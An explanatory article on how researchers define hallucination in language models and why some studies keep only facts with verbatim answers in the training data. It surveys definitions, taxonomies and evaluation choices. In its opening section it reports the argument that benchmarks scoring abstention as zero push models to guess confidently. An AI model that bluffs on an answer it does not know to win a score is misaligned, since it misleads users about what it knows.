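# Definitions of hallucination in language models, and why some studies keep only facts with verbatim answers in the training data

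## Facts in language models and the first uses of the word hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. They sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths, and people commonly call these errors hallucinations. Researchers have no generally accepted definition of the word and apply it to several kinds of error. Some studies count only errors about facts whose correct answer appeared word for word in the text the model learned from. One reason for this restriction is that a wrong answer can have many different causes.

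In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Several different failures could produce these replies. The birthday may never have appeared in the model's training text, or it may have appeared only once, too rarely for the model to learn it. The text may have contained a wrong date. Or the model may have learned the right date fairly well but given another because it picks its words partly at random. Later training may also contribute. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which favors guessing.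 These causes need different remedies, such as more text, cleaner text or less randomness, but a reader can't tell from the wrong date which cause produced it.

### How a model learns and produces a fact

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software runs the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, without labels marking sentences as true or false. The software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next in the text slightly more probable.

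If the training text doesn't contain a person's birthday, the best available prediction after "her birthday is" gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly and then names a date will be wrong about 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically that, more generally, a model that fits its training text well should still generate some errors even if the text contains none. A program that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be a very poor model of language. They also reject the idea that word-by-word prediction causes the errors, since their argument applies to any model that imitates the distribution of the text, however it generates its output.

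A trained model stores whatever it retains about Kalai across its parameters, not in a table of birthdays. Researchers call such information parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from text that a user supplies in the prompt. How well a model retains a fact depends partly on how often the fact came up in training, which depends on how often it occurs in the text and on the number of epochs, or complete passes through the text. A birthday that appears on 3 pages comes up 60 times in 20 epochs. Developers of large models have usually gone through most of their text only about once, whereas researchers experimenting with small data sets can make many passes.

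A setting called the sampling temperature controls how the software uses the model's probabilities to draw each token. At temperature 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the likelier tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest one. For any temperature T above 0, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If a date is a single token, and a model gives the right date 60% and one wrong date 40%, it will err four times in ten at temperature 1, about three times in ten at temperature 0.5, and never at 0. If the wrong date were the likelier one, the model would give it every time at temperature 0. The share of wrong answers therefore depends partly on the settings, even when the model's parameters are fixed.

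One more idea matters for comparing small and large models. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate a model's average prediction error to its size and its data. Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind fitted this one in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for any model, because text is never fully predictable, and the other two terms shrink as the model or the data grows. The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to N times D, so with a fixed compute budget, a bigger model must be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion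 tokens, outperformed the earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the text. People now call this the Chinchilla rule. It concerns the average error over all tokens, and birthdays make up very few of them, so a model that does well by the rule can still get rare facts wrong.

### Translation and summarization

The word "hallucination" came to language research from computer vision, where it had a somewhat positive meaning. It meant filling in plausible detail, for instance to sharpen a low-resolution picture, as Ji, Lee and colleagues recount in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022). Machine translation researchers came to use the word for a fault.

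Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English systems on separate kinds of text, including law, software documentation, subtitles and the Koran, and tested each system on the other kinds. The Koran system translated the German for "Look around you", a line from the subtitles, as "Take heed of your own souls", and the software system translated it as "Switches to paused". Older statistical systems also did badly on this sentence, but they tended to leave German words untranslated ("Schaue by dich around"), so a reader could see that something had failed. Koehn and Knowles worried that the "hallucinated content" in the fluent version would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign text.

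Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used "hallucination" as a technical term for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, required that the output be fluent as well as unrelated to the source. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, complained that the field lacked clear categories. They dropped the fluency requirement, so output that repeated phrases in a loop also counted. One of their systems translated a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls into text that began "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

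Raunak and colleagues also tested 100 training sentences that their systems had memorized most strongly, meaning that a system translated the sentence much better if it had been in the training data than if it had not. They put one common word in front of each sentence, translated it again, and counted a hallucination if a passable translation had turned into something with almost no overlap. This happened for 51 of the memorized sentences and for 1 of 100 others drawn at random. Having seen a sentence in training evidently did not prevent hallucination. But the size of the effect depended on how memorization was measured. When the measure was exact match of the whole output instead of overlapping characters, the counts were 8 and 4.

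In all of this work, whether an output was a hallucination depended on how it related to the source sentence, not on whether it was true. "Take heed of your own souls" is hardly false, but it is a hallucination because it has nothing to do with the German source.

Truth was harder to leave out of the definition for summaries, because a summary can add correct information that isn't in its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any span of words that the input document did not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document were exempt, but other additions counted even if they were true. One of the paper's examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, which doesn't give the year of the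 election. A model's summary and the journalist's own summary both correctly placed the election in 2016, so the definition counts the year as a hallucination in both.

Maynez and colleagues split hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. For example, one article mentions Sadiq Khan as a likely rival, and a summary of it called him a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document doesn't contain, such as the "Nigel" in "Nigel Goldsmith".

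They then had three annotators judge five summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by different systems and one by the BBC's journalists. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators had marked at least one word of it. The share of hallucinated summaries was between 73.1% and 79.3% for the four systems and 76.9% for the journalists. The journalists' sentences serve as introductions to the articles and often contain facts that the article doesn't repeat. Intrinsic hallucinations appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' summaries, compared with at least 16.9% for every system.

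In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. That figure may be somewhat too high, because a summary counted as true only if all three annotators called it true, so split votes seem to have counted as errors. Still, most of the systems' additions were clearly mistakes. Maynez and colleagues left the journalists' summaries out of this round because they presumed these were factual. If that is right, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries count as hallucinated when checked against the article, but almost none do when checked against facts about the world.

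Ji and colleagues brought these lines of work together in their survey. They defined hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and most later authors start from that wording. They also gave the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations its standard form. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is content the source can neither confirm nor refute. If an article says that American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds a remark about vaccine trials in China, which the article doesn't mention, contains an extrinsic one, though the remark may well be true.

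This differs slightly from what Maynez and colleagues meant. They classified the Khan error as intrinsic because the model had rearranged material from the Goldsmith article. Under the later wording it should be extrinsic, because the article neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that Khan was once mayor. Anyone comparing intrinsic rates across studies has to check which definition the annotators used.

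By then, the meaning of "source" already varied by task. Ji and colleagues list a document for summaries, a table of data for reports generated from data, and the earlier conversation or outside knowledge for dialogue. Language models can sometimes exactly reproduce a private email address or phone number from their training text, and Ji and colleagues class this as hallucination because the information is not in the source that the user provided. Under a definition that takes the training text as the reference, the same output would be correct.

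### Answers without a source text

Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday provides no document. Ji and colleagues saw that question answering was a gap in their scheme. The field had no standard definition of hallucination in question answering, and they noted that existing work mostly treated world knowledge as the source. Questions asked without a document became the main case once general-purpose chatbots spread.

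Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, judge that the meaning of the word has "considerably expanded" as a result. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination: output that conflicts with the user's input, with what the model wrote earlier, and with established knowledge of the world. Only the first matches the older usage in translation and summarization. Most recent research concerns the third, and they note that no authoritative source exists for judging it. Someone has to choose among many databases and encyclopedias for each question. Zhang and colleagues also count everything unverifiable as a conflict with world knowledge, to keep the standard clear. They concede that many would object, for example when the output is a sensible idea for a research paper, which no reference work could confirm.

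*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the judgment depends on the reference used to check the answer. A user gives a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text provided, while a researcher who studies factual questions might call it correct. They agree on the facts but check the answer against different references, which is why Liu and colleagues build their formal definition around the reference.

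Even the standard terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" change meaning when there is no source document. Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the user's prompt. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts "the training data or external reality", but the training data and reality can disagree. This doesn't affect their mathematical results, because they assume that all the training text is valid and therefore can't support a false statement, but real training text isn't guaranteed to be valid.

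The choice of reference is easy to miss in the birthday example because Kalai knows his own birthday. An evaluator with thousands of questions about strangers lacks that knowledge and has to check the answers against an encyclopedia, a database, a web search or the training text itself. If the only page about a person in the training text gives the wrong birthday and the model repeats it, the answer is a hallucination when judged by the birth certificate, but it matches what the model learned. If no page gives the birthday and the model guesses a date, it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A correct guess would match the birth certificate but have no support in the training text.

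## How far researchers disagree about the definition

Researchers disagree about more than which reference to use, so two who check the same answers against the same birth certificate can still report different hallucination rates. Several groups have tried to measure this disagreement by collecting definitions from published papers and questioning the researchers who write them.

### Surveys of papers and researchers

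For *AI Hallucinations* (2024), Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta made the widest search, covering 14 databases of medical and technical literature for work published between January 2013 and the start of October 2023. They found about 3,750 records, and manual screening left 333 that defined hallucination for language models. They concluded that no consistent definition exists. Even translation researchers differed, describing hallucinated output as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate", and "abnormal and unrelated".

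Some papers took their definition from a paper they cited, so the 333 definitions are not all independent. Over half of the papers (170) concern academic work or health, and only 23 concern translation or summarization. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions outside computer science that predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the collection therefore consists of descriptions of ChatGPT's mistakes, written during its first year by newcomers to the subject. To compare fields, Maleki and colleagues had ChatGPT extract the key points from each field's definitions. The summaries are rather alike and are weak evidence of how the fields differ. The definitions themselves, in a long appendix, are more informative.

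Venkit and colleagues (2024) kept to natural language processing, the field that builds and studies systems for handling text. They audited 103 publications and surveyed 171 practitioners. As Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, summarize the results, the meaning of the term had drifted here too, and researchers' definitions did not match what affected users experience. The same audit found that the share of papers defining the term at all had fallen steadily since 2021, according to Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*

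A more recent audit by Kim and colleagues gives the clearest breakdown. They took all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by definition. In 40% of the papers, any factually incorrect output counted as a hallucination, however tentatively the model put it. Another 35% counted only confident or plausible errors. A further 21% counted output unfaithful to a document the model had been given, and the remaining 4% counted output that contradicted itself.

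No definition has a majority even in this fairly small group of specialists. Some of the split arises because researchers study different tasks. Those who study summaries, for example, have a document to check them against, while those who study birthdays don't. The split between the 40% and 35% groups is harder to explain this way, because both study factual errors. They would disagree about whether a wrong date counts as a hallucination when the model introduces it with "I'm not sure, but maybe". Some authors in the larger group may never have considered such answers, though, in which case they haven't taken a position on them.

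Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, collecting the answers before revealing their own hypotheses. Twenty-three said that hallucination should be kept apart from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. The sample was small and voluntary, and the question covered both a model's statement that it is unsure and a researcher's estimate of how unsure the model is, calculated for instance from token probabilities. So the survey is decent evidence that these authors want some distinction, but weaker evidence about where they would draw it.

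The matching figure for published work comes from the audit, in which 23% of the papers treated hallucination and uncertainty as distinct. This could be too high, because it includes papers that acknowledged the difference without acting on it. It could also be too low, because it leaves out every paper that defined hallucination as unfaithfulness or inconsistency, some of which Kim and colleagues classed as drawing the distinction.

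The survey also asked which dimensions matter most for sorting hallucinations into types. The most popular answer, chosen by 19 of the 24 authors, was whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has. The next, chosen by 18, was whether the error arises from the training data or during generation. Very few chose the type of task. These authors mostly want to classify errors by cause, but none of the four definitions in the audit mentions a cause, so a wrong birthday counts as a factual error whether the right date was missing from the training data or appeared there a thousand times.

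### What the definitions disagree about

One dispute is whether a hallucination has to be false or merely unsupported. In the appendix by Maleki and colleagues, some definitions require a mismatch with the real world and others require a mismatch with the input. A few from 2023 refer to the training data. One of these combines both conditions, describing a confident response that contains false information the training data doesn't support.

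A researcher who requires only that a hallucination be false would count a wrong birthday copied from the training text, but not a lucky guess that turns out to be right. One who requires only that the answer lack support in the training text would count the lucky guess but not the copied error. A researcher who requires both would count neither, and so would report the lowest rate of the three from the same set of answers.

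Researchers also disagree about how an error must be presented to count as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues describe a range of positions, from requiring only fluent, coherent text to requiring unwarranted certainty, and they take the stricter view. They argue that current models are nearly always fluent, so fluency no longer distinguishes one output from another. They also argue that an error stated with certainty is more dangerous because it gives the reader no cue to check it.

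Kim and colleagues call a response confident if its wording doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. By that standard, all three of DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays for Kalai were confident, since the model stated each date without a hedge. But it gave a different date each time, which suggests that its probabilities didn't strongly favor any of them. A researcher who measured confidence from those probabilities might call the same answers uncertain.

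Researchers also disagree about which unit to count. Müller and colleagues review several tests that use different units. FActScore breaks a text into single facts and checks each against a knowledge base, RAGTruth marks the faulty stretches of text, and HaluEval supplies yes-or-no labels. If a biography makes 20 claims and one is false, the hallucination rate is 5% as a share of claims and 100% as a share of biographies.

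The gap widens as answers get longer. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, then about 64% of 20-claim biographies will contain at least one false claim, compared with 5% of one-claim answers. A model that writes longer answers will look much less reliable when researchers count whole answers, even if its individual claims are no less reliable.

### One restaurant under three classifications

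In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) found that existing categories of hallucination overlap and leave gaps even on the very simple task of turning a few items of data into a sentence. For example, if the data state that a restaurant's food is Italian and its price is low, a correct output would be "an affordable Italian restaurant".

Three published classifications divide errors differently. Dušek and Kasner (2020) use two categories: hallucination, where the output doesn't follow from the input, and omission, where the input doesn't follow from the output. Both can apply to the same output. Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into intrinsic (contradicting the source) and extrinsic (going beyond it). Thomson and Reiter (2020) sort errors mainly by what is wrong in the text, such as a number, a name or another word, with a separate category for claims that nobody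 can check.

Four faulty outputs then receive these labels:

| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter | van Deemter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an Italian restaurant" | omission | no category | no category | too weak |
| "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | hallucination | extrinsic | wrong word | too strong |
| "a veggie restaurant" | hallucination and omission | extrinsic | wrong word | independent of the input |
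| "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | hallucination and omission | intrinsic | no category | contradicts the input |

Dušek and Kasner's scheme can't distinguish the last two outputs, even though "veggie" might be true of this restaurant and "Norwegian" conflicts with the data. Ji and colleagues' scheme distinguishes those two but groups the second with the third, although the third also omits the cuisine and the price. It has no category for the first output, whose only fault is a missing price. Van Deemter concedes in a footnote that the labels under Thomson and Reiter's scheme are debatable. Another reader could treat "Norwegian" as a wrong name, because it refers to Norway, and "veggie" as a claim that nobody can check.

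The last column is van Deemter's own proposal, which is based on logical entailment. A ⊨ B (A entails B) means that B must be true whenever A is true. The input and output match if input ⊨ output and output ⊨ input. If only input ⊨ output holds, the output is too weak, and if only output ⊨ input holds, it is too strong. If neither holds, the two contradict each other if the input entails that the output is false (input ⊨ ¬output), and otherwise they are independent.

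Two rarer faults have their own subcategories. A description can be so weak that it is true of every restaurant, as in "Italian or not", or it can contradict itself, as in "a veggie steak restaurant".

This scheme is tidier than the earlier ones and fills their gaps, but it still depends on background assumptions. "Norwegian" contradicts the data only if a restaurant can't serve both Italian and Norwegian food, and the data don't include that assumption. The scheme also doesn't measure how much is wrong. It puts "a Norwegian restaurant" in the same category as "an affordable Norwegian restaurant", although the first also omits the price. "The cat is on the mat" is grouped with "a veggie restaurant" because both are logically independent of the input.

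Ordinary language also makes it hard to judge whether a text follows from its input. If the data give a temperature above 22 °C, it isn't clear whether "It's a warm day" follows. In a pilot study of commercial advertisements, van Deemter and colleagues found sentences such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", which no data could support. They encouraged annotators to let these pass because nobody could easily prove them false in court. Van Deemter admits that annotators who do this are judging whether the text is likely to be true as well as whether it follows from the input.

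The full scheme applies only when the task is to express everything in the input. A summary should follow from its document but has to leave most of it out, so the test for omissions needs changing. A question about someone's birthday supplies no input to express, so the evaluator has to ask whether the answer is true and informative enough. Van Deemter doubts that anyone can always settle this objectively, for example with a political essay.

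One possible solution is to treat all of the training data as the input. But a collection that large tends to contradict itself, as van Deemter notes, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose one page gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July and another gives 15 June. Since a person has only one birthday, the pages contradict each other, so any date follows from them and no answer could be a hallucination. Avoiding this result requires a paraconsistent logic, which tolerates contradictions but considerably complicates the meaning of "follows from". Checking only whether an answer appears in the text avoids this problem because it involves no inference.

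### Objections to yes-or-no labels

All of these schemes assume that an output either belongs in a category or doesn't. Ehud Reiter, who co-wrote one of the three classifications, objected to this in a September 2025 blog post, *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*. He wrote that almost all the academic work he sees treats hallucination as a yes-or-no matter, which he considers too simple for real use.

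Some errors do far more damage than others. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting would probably have no effect. A system with more hallucinations can therefore be the better one if fewer of them are serious. This is a good argument against comparing systems by a bare count but a weak one against yes-or-no labels, because an evaluator can first decide whether each statement is a hallucination and then grade the severity of those that are.

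True but misleading statements are harder to classify. Reiter would count any statement as a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue. He gives the example of a basketball report that reads, "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts." Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team.

van Deemter raises the related case of a weather forecast that leaves out a hurricane. Listeners will infer that no hurricane is coming, though every sentence they heard may have been correct. If such cases count, an evaluator can't settle the matter by comparing an output with a reference. The evaluator also needs to know what readers will infer, and a reader who follows basketball closely would not be misled about Thomas.

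In other cases people disagree about the meaning of the words. Readers disagreed about "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. Whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close" depends on the tourist. Reiter also notes that the number of hallucinations in a text can depend on how one analyzes it. If a medical summary states both that there is "no family history of bowel issues" and that the patient's father had colon cancer, an evaluator can be sure that one of the statements is wrong without knowing which.

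Müller and colleagues rely most on readers' judgments, using a questionnaire instead of labels. They had 193 people each try two of five commercial chatbots. Participants asked some questions whose answers they knew or could easily check, and some trick questions about invented people or impossible events. They then rated ten statements about each chatbot. On a scale from −1 to 1, the chatbots averaged 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for how easy it was to find and verify sources, and 0.09 for presenting errors openly instead of making them sound convincing.

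However, nobody checked the chatbots' answers, so a chatbot would score well if users didn't notice its errors. Müller and colleagues say they measured perceived reliability, not a hallucination rate. The scale therefore can't replace yes-or-no labels, though it does pick up harm that a count of errors would miss.

Most of the difficulties Reiter raises shrink when a question has a short factual answer. A birthday is right or wrong, and nobody has to interpret "close" or "frontcourt" to check it. Researchers who want clean labels therefore have a good reason to study such questions, although much of what people ask chatbots to write is very different.

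### Whether to keep the word

Some researchers would prefer to drop the term "hallucination". Ji and colleagues defended it by analogy with psychology, where a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real. Østergaard and colleagues replied in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that a language model has no sensory perceptions, and that its errors come from its data and prompts. According to Maleki and colleagues, Østergaard's group also objected that the metaphor stigmatizes people with mental illness, particularly schizophrenia, by associating their condition with faulty software.

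One popular replacement is "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that people produce to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. It doesn't imply perception, but it is also a medical term, so it only partly answers the objection about stigma. It also suggests a cause, since, as Kim and colleagues point out, the clinical term refers to errors from missing or inaccessible knowledge. They reserve "confabulation" for one type of error, which persists however one rephrases the question, and keep "hallucination" as the general term.

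"Fabrication" has no such medical history. Kim and colleagues report that about 40% of respondents in an earlier survey of researchers preferred it. Maleki and colleagues also favor it, along with "stochastic parroting" (repeating patterns in the training data without understanding) and "hasty generalization" (making a strong claim based on too little data). But these terms also carry assumptions. One definition of "fact fabrication" in their review requires that the invented information be absent from the training data. Under that definition, a wrong birthday copied from a web page in the training data would not count as fabrication, and the evaluator would need another word for it.

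In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject both "hallucinating" and "lying" in favor of "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters, who misrepresent what they are up to, from liars, who misrepresent the facts or their beliefs about them. A Language Log post about the article, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes his remark that "bullshit need not be false". Hicks and colleagues argue that programs like ChatGPT can't be concerned with truth and are designed to produce text that merely looks as if it could be true. They think the choice of word matters because descriptions of a new technology guide policymakers and the public.

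The term "bullshit" is of little use for counting errors, however well it describes chatbots. The argument for the term is based on how chatbots work, which is the same whether their answers are right or wrong. If a model gives one correct birthday and one wrong one, both answers are bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. A researcher who wants to know how often the model is wrong still needs a term for the wrong answer.

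The practical objection to all of these proposals is that "hallucination" is now too established to replace. Maleki and colleagues, who want to replace it, note that "hallucinate" was a word of the year in 2023 and that Dictionary.com recorded a 46% rise in searches for it. Kim and colleagues found 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title at five conferences. Liu and colleagues keep the word and propose a unified definition.

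Replacing the word "hallucination" wouldn't settle much, though its popularity doesn't make it a good word. Müller and colleagues take the criticisms seriously but conclude that the measurement problem remains, since users encounter confident falsehoods whatever they are called. An evaluator who switched to "fabrication" would still have to decide whether to count hedged answers, copied errors and lucky guesses. The replacements are also no better defined so far. Some of the papers that Maleki and colleagues list as using "confabulation" or "fabrication" give no definition.

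## What every working definition has to specify

Whatever term an evaluator uses, labeling an answer requires choosing what to check it against, which source takes precedence if two conflict, and which statements in the answer to check. Liu and colleagues build their formal definition from these choices. They argue that all existing definitions involve the same choices, usually unstated, and differ mainly in what was chosen.

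### How the framework labels an answer

One of their examples is a news article about an invented company, TechCorp, which reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected. Its chief executive blames supply problems. A model's summary gives the correct revenue, but in it TechCorp has beaten expectations and the chief executive praises the company's strong performance.

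To label the summary, an evaluator first needs a reference world model, W, which is the standard for checking the output. This differs from the usual meaning of "world model", an AI system's internal picture of its surroundings. Formally, W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible world states, H is the set of possible histories (such as instructions and earlier conversation), and R is a set of rules about which states and histories can occur together. For the TechCorp summary, S holds the facts in the article, H holds the instruction to summarize it, and R includes the rule that the article is complete and authoritative. In other tasks, W could be a database, a computer program or a set of medical guidelines.

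The view function, V(W, x), selects the part of W that the model can see when it receives the input x. The summarizing model sees the whole article. If someone asks a model who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and supplies no documents, the model sees none of W and has to rely on its parametric knowledge. W still includes the official Nobel records, which list Jon Fosse as the winner, so the answer "Haruki Murakami" is wrong.

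The conflict policy, P, determines which source prevails when sources disagree. For the summary, the article overrides any outside knowledge. The evaluator then breaks the output y into a set of separate claims, C(y), and applies a truth function to each claim c:

T(x, c) = true, false or unknown

An output y counts as a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y). In the TechCorp summary, the claim about revenue is true but the other two are false, so the summary is a hallucination. T depends on the reference W and the policy P, so changing either can change the result.

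This condition doesn't include V. V can affect the result through P, which ranks the sources in view, but the result doesn't depend on whether the model had any chance of knowing the answer. A researcher who wants to account for that has to add a condition about exposure, such as keeping only facts whose answers appear verbatim in the training data.

Liu and colleagues treat the simpler option, a list of correct answers, as a special case in which W never changes and T just looks up the answer. They want the fuller version for tasks where the truth depends on earlier events. In a game, for example, whether a player can see an object may depend on whether the player has picked up a lamp.

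### Sherlock Holmes under two references

The model's reply contains two claims, that Sherlock Holmes is fictional and that he has no real address. The table gives the truth function's value for each claim and for the answer a model would have given by copying from the passage.

| Claim | W is the passage | W is the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | unknown | true |
| Holmes has no real address | false | true |
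| **Label for the model's reply** | **hallucination** | **not a hallucination** |
| Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street | true | false |
| **Label for the obedient reply** | **not a hallucination** | **hallucination** |

Both labels flip, although neither reply has changed. On a test made up only of questions like this, a model that always followed the passage would have a hallucination rate of 0% under one reference and 100% under the other.

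The conflict policy can have the same effect when W stays fixed. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of an input that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998, the correct year. Suppose W includes both the input and general knowledge. If P prioritizes the input, the answer is a hallucination, which is how *The Map of Misbelief* classifies it. If P prioritizes general knowledge, the answer is correct. The better policy depends on the use. Someone who mistyped the year would probably want the correction, but someone who wants a summary of a novel in which Google starts in 2001 would not.

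### The training data as the reference

The verbatim restriction is another setting of the same components. Let D be a training set that stores each fact as a triplet of subject, predicate and object, such as (Kalai, birthday, a date). Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained language models on data of this form. In their case W is D. The model sees none of D while it answers, and P has little to do because the facts in D are consistent with one another. Each output makes a single claim, (s, p, o), and the truth function checks whether that triplet belongs to the set:

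T(x, c) = true if (s, p, o) is in D

T(x, c) = false if (s, p, o) is not in D, but D contains some other object for the pair (s, p)

If D contains nothing about Kalai's birthday, neither line applies, so the sensible value is "unknown". The restriction excludes such questions, so every remaining answer is either true or false.

The second line depends on a closed-world assumption, which treats anything a database doesn't list as false. This is safe for birthdays, since a person has only one, but riskier for the tracks on an album. If D listed 9 of an album's 12 tracks and a model correctly worked out a tenth, that track would be counted as false. Hron and colleagues therefore kept all the objects for a subject and predicate together when they split their data.

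Researchers who test commercial models usually can't inspect D, so they need a substitute. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also judges extrinsic hallucinations against the training data and treats factual accuracy separately. It generates questions from Wikipedia, which developers very probably included in training. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) calls this a "documented approximation" of what the model has seen. According to that paper, separating hallucination from factual accuracy is appealing because judging accuracy requires an outside authority on the world, whereas judging hallucination only requires comparing the answer with the evidence the model was supposed to use. In the framework's terms, judging hallucination still needs a W, but a smaller one that is easier to obtain.

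### Questions with no complete reference

No database covers everything people ask chatbots about. Liu and colleagues accept that open-domain questions have no single complete W. They recommend a bounded reference that suits the task and has a version number or date, such as a Wikipedia snapshot or a set of clinical guidelines. The evaluator then judges whether an answer is consistent with that reference and no longer claims to judge absolute truth.

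This is sensible advice, but a bounded reference doesn't guarantee correct labels. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology as their reference. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from its parametric knowledge. Their software split the answers into claims, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the claims against passages that it retrieved from the guidelines. Masimov and colleagues then went through all 606 claims that the checker had marked as contradicting the guidelines:

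| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A true hallucination | 284 | 47% |
| An error by the checker | 235 | 39% |
| A difference between sources | 50 | 8% |
| A difference between versions of a guideline | 37 | 6% |

The 606 include repeats because the checker examined the same answers under four retrieval set-ups. The shares are therefore less precise than they look, but they still show two kinds of problem. The 87 claims in the bottom two rows depend on the choice of W, and an evaluator could in principle settle them in advance by stating which source and version counts. The checker's 235 errors are failures to apply T correctly, so stating W more carefully wouldn't remove them. A second model rejudged 906 of the decisions and agreed with the first on 74.2%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was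 only 0.505.

Set membership largely avoids errors of this second kind, because a program can look up a triplet without interpreting a guideline. This is a strong practical reason to use set membership, but the method works only for answers that can be written as triplets.

### Choosing the claims and handling unknown ones

The definition also assumes that someone has already turned the output into claims. Liu and colleagues call this a design decision for whoever builds the test, and point out that every evaluation of free text requires it. They ask only that evaluators let others inspect their choice.

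This choice can determine whether an evaluator finds a hallucination, as in Liu and colleagues' example of a web agent, a model that operates a browser. The agent has to click the "Submit" button on a payment form, but the form has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a button with the identifier "submit-btn" and announces that it will click Submit. Liu and colleagues extract the claims that such a button exists and that a Submit button is available, both of which are false. The agent stated neither claim outright, so an evaluator had to infer them from what it did. A more lenient evaluator might extract only the claim that the form has a button for submitting the payment. That claim is true, because "Confirm Payment" presumably does this, so the evaluator would find no hallucination.

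Hedged statements raise a similar problem. Liu and colleagues insist that an evaluator shouldn't treat "X is likely true" as if it were "X is true". Their definition excludes vague hedges and covers only those that can be falsified, such as "X is 70% likely". But a single outcome can't show that 70% was wrong. If a model gives a 70% chance that Kalai's birthday is 3 July, and it is actually in autumn, the estimate could still have been right. Showing that such estimates are off would take a large batch of them, but the definition applies to one output at a time.

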